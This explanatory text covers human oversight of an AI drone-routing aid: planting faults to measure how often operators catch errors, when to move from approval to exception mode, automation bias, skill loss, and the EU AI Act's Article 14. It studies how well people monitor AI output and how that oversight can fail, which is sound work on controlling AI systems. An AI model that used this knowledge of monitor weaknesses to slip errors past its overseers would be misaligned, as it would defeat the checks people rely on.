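Suppose the station wants to show that its operators catch more than 80 per cent of faults. If they caught exactly 80 per cent, their chance of catching 13 in a row would be 0.8 to the power of 13, or 5.5 per cent. For 14 in a row it would be 4.4 per cent. The station therefore needs to plant at least 14 faults, and the operators need to catch them all, to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If the operators miss one, the station needs to plant at least 22 in total.

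| Claim, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if operators miss none | Faults needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Detection rate above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Detection rate above 95% | 59 | 93 |

These are minimum numbers, and good operators will often fail such a short test. An operator who catches 90 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 14 out of 14. To give her an 80 per cent chance of showing that she catches more than 80 per cent, the station would need to test her on roughly 80 faults.

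The faults should also have different causes, because 14 routes over the same relocated missile battery are close to a single test. If 14 operators each catch one fault, the result describes the group's average, and one of them may still miss most errors.

Testers would have to wait about 1,400 assignments, or nearly eight hours of checking, for an aid that is 99 per cent reliable to make 14 real errors. Planting faults more often saves time, but operators may start looking for them, as the engineering students did after training with frequent failures.

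False rejections are easier to measure because most assignments are correct. If operators overrule none of 299 correct assignments, the station can claim with 95 per cent confidence that their false rejection rate is below 1 per cent.

### Faults that are too obvious

Planted faults should be about as hard to notice as real ones. Suppose one in five of the aid's real errors is obvious, such as a route that needs more fuel than the drone can carry, and the rest come from outdated maps. An operator who catches 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 30 per cent of the map errors detects 43 per cent overall. If the tester plants 14 faults and all are fuel errors, the operator has about an even chance of catching every one, which would suggest a detection rate above 80 per cent.

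The best models for planted faults are errors revealed by failed flights and random audits. Errors that operators have already corrected are poorer models because they tend to be the easiest for operators to find. The tester also has to change everything that a real error would change. If she moves a route but leaves the old flight time on the screen, the mismatch may reveal the fault.

Before the test, experienced colleagues should look for the faults with plenty of time and no other work. If none of them can find a fault, the display probably lacks the evidence, and the station should fix it before judging the operators.

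An easy test can show that a supervisory mode is failing, but a high score on one is much less informative. Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, so there is little reason to expect them to do better with subtle ones.

### Operators who know about the test

People are likely to check more carefully when they know someone is watching for mistakes. One way to detect this is to compare how long they spend on each check during the test and in normal work. If an operator takes 20 seconds during the test and eight seconds on an ordinary shift, her detection rate in the test probably overstates her normal one.

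Keeping the test secret would avoid this at first, but operators would eventually find out and might stop trusting the people who run the station. It is better to tell them that planted faults will appear at unannounced times, and to explain each one afterwards. Over several months, operators get used to knowing that a fault could appear. A station that handles 500 assignments a day could plant a fault in one of every 250 and collect 14 results in a week.

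The software must hold any planted assignment that an operator misses, so that no drone flies a dangerous route because of a test. Operators should also respond to a planted fault as they would to a real one. Otherwise, testing could lead them to dismiss a real dangerous route as "probably a test".

### Moving from approval to exception mode

Many organisations plan to start in approval mode and move to exception mode as their confidence grows. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including defence, banking, energy and business software. Human approval was the usual arrangement. Many of the interviewees expected people to move into a monitoring role, but few organisations had made that change.

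A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at first, with the organisation gradually loosening supervision as it trained the system and gained confidence in it. Another practitioner expected a similar move but said that he did not trust AI at all. He relied on human validation, risk assessment and tests that the software must pass before it can proceed. His case shows that an organisation can loosen supervision based on external checks, without anyone first having to trust the system more.

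Confidence is a poor guide if it comes mainly from how operators feel or how seldom they object. For example, a station that switched to exception mode once operators approved 98 per cent of the aid's recommendations could be giving the aid more authority because operators had stopped reading the recommendations before approving them.

A practitioner in airline crew planning described a different problem, where outputs are right eight times out of ten but nobody can tell which two are wrong. He also found AI most valuable in real-time recovery from disruptions, where results arrive within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where they take weeks. Bosch and colleagues conclude that trust based on outcomes works poorly when feedback is slow or failures go unnoticed. Drone operators who hear only about crashes could therefore grow confident while dozens of drones photograph the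 wrong site.

The underwater consultant also recalled that engineers once gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The stop worked, and the trial was in a controlled environment, but the vehicle's earlier record had not shown how it would behave with more autonomy.

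Before a station loosens supervision, it needs answers to several questions that a trust questionnaire cannot provide.

| Question | Useful evidence | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aid accurate enough by itself? | An independent audit of its original output for the kind of case concerned | A high approval rate |
| Will operators still catch errors? | Planted faults in exception mode during busy periods | The detection rate in approval mode |
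| Can anyone undo an error that passes? | A timed rehearsal, such as recalling a drone after takeoff | The existence of a stop button |
| Does the evidence still apply? | New tests after each change to the software or its data | Long experience with an older version |
| Is the change worth making? | Expected costs at the ratio agreed in advance | Operators' preferences |

If the station audits 299 randomly chosen assignments for one kind of flight, such as flights over open sea, and finds no serious errors, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such assignments contain one. It could then loosen supervision for those flights alone and keep requiring approval for flights over towns.

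The station should also decide beforehand what test result would lead it to reverse the change. Operators who still caught 80 per cent of errors would miss six or more of 14 planted faults only about 4 per cent of the time. Six or more misses would therefore be a good reason to bring back approval while someone looks for the cause.

Bosch and colleagues propose that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's means of supporting it, such as testing, reliable data, technical containment and human oversight. They argue that giving a system too much authority is dangerous and giving it too little wastes the safeguards. They derived this "alignment hypothesis" from interviews with practitioners and have not tested it. The interviews record what the practitioners planned and believed, but include no measurements of whether decisions became more or less accurate after a change of mode.

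An organisation is also not always free to change its supervisory mode. The defence practitioner said that national law, not a lack of technical ability, prevented his organisation from moving to human monitoring of lethal decisions.

### Loss of skill over time

An operator who passes every test in her first month may do worse two years later because she has had less practice planning routes herself. Mitchell and colleagues connect this concern to an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills decline, and the less prepared she is when she has to intervene.

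Beginners may never acquire the skill at all. One practitioner told Bosch and colleagues that AI tools made senior engineers more productive but junior engineers less effective, because the juniors could not judge what the tools produced. A banking practitioner described employees who let AI do their core thinking and then lost the ability to evaluate its output. Most of the organisations in the study were doing little or nothing systematic about these effects.

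These are observations by experienced people, who did not test anyone's skill before and after. Mitchell and colleagues cite an early study in which people who wrote essays with AI had lower brain connectivity, but that is very indirect evidence about whether an operator can still spot a bad route.

Even a moderate loss of skill could remove the benefit of review. In the three-mode comparison, operators in approval mode catch 40 per cent of the aid's errors, and joint accuracy is 95.1 per cent. If their detection rate fell to 30 per cent and their false rejection rate stayed the same, joint accuracy would be 94.6 per cent, lower than that of the aid alone.

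Joint accuracy can also hide the loss. If the aid's accuracy improves from 95 to 97 per cent while the operators' detection rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, joint accuracy still rises from 95.1 to 95.7 per cent. The station would have to test the operators separately to notice the decline.

An organization could test operators' unaided skills every six months by asking them to plan a set of past assignments without the aid and to recover from a simulated failure. Each test should use different cases of equal difficulty so that operators cannot rely on memory. A fall from 85 to 75 correct out of 100 could be due to chance for one operator, but the same fall across ten operators would be strong evidence of a real decline.

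Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and designing work to preserve their skills. For drone operators, that work could include regular manual planning. Such practice may be needed most in routing mode, where operators see mostly awkward cases and could gradually forget what an ordinary good route looks like. The six-monthly tests could show whether any of these measures preserves the detection rate.

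### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act covers certain uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a purely military drone station.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for it must be able to:

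- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

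The article does not prescribe a supervisory mode or set a minimum detection rate, a maximum false rejection rate or a workload limit. It also does not require anyone to show that a person and the system together make better decisions than the system alone. A provider could explain automation bias clearly to every operator without finding out whether they catch more errors as a result.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Workload, incentives and staffing also affect how well those people check, and a provider has little control over these conditions.

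Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the correct decision would have been. Planted faults solve this problem where the answer is clear, such as when a file belongs to the wrong person. Where experts disagree about the right decision, a test can still show whether officials notice missing evidence or a factual mistake, but not whether their final judgement was correct.

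Technical standards could make the requirement more specific. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that standards should refer to current research on automation bias. A draft European standard contains requirements and guidance on transparency and human oversight, according to a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026). ISS approved its project to adopt the standard in March 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

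The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those in education and asylum. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because they are products covered by the safety laws in Annex I or help keep such products safe.

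High-risk systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.
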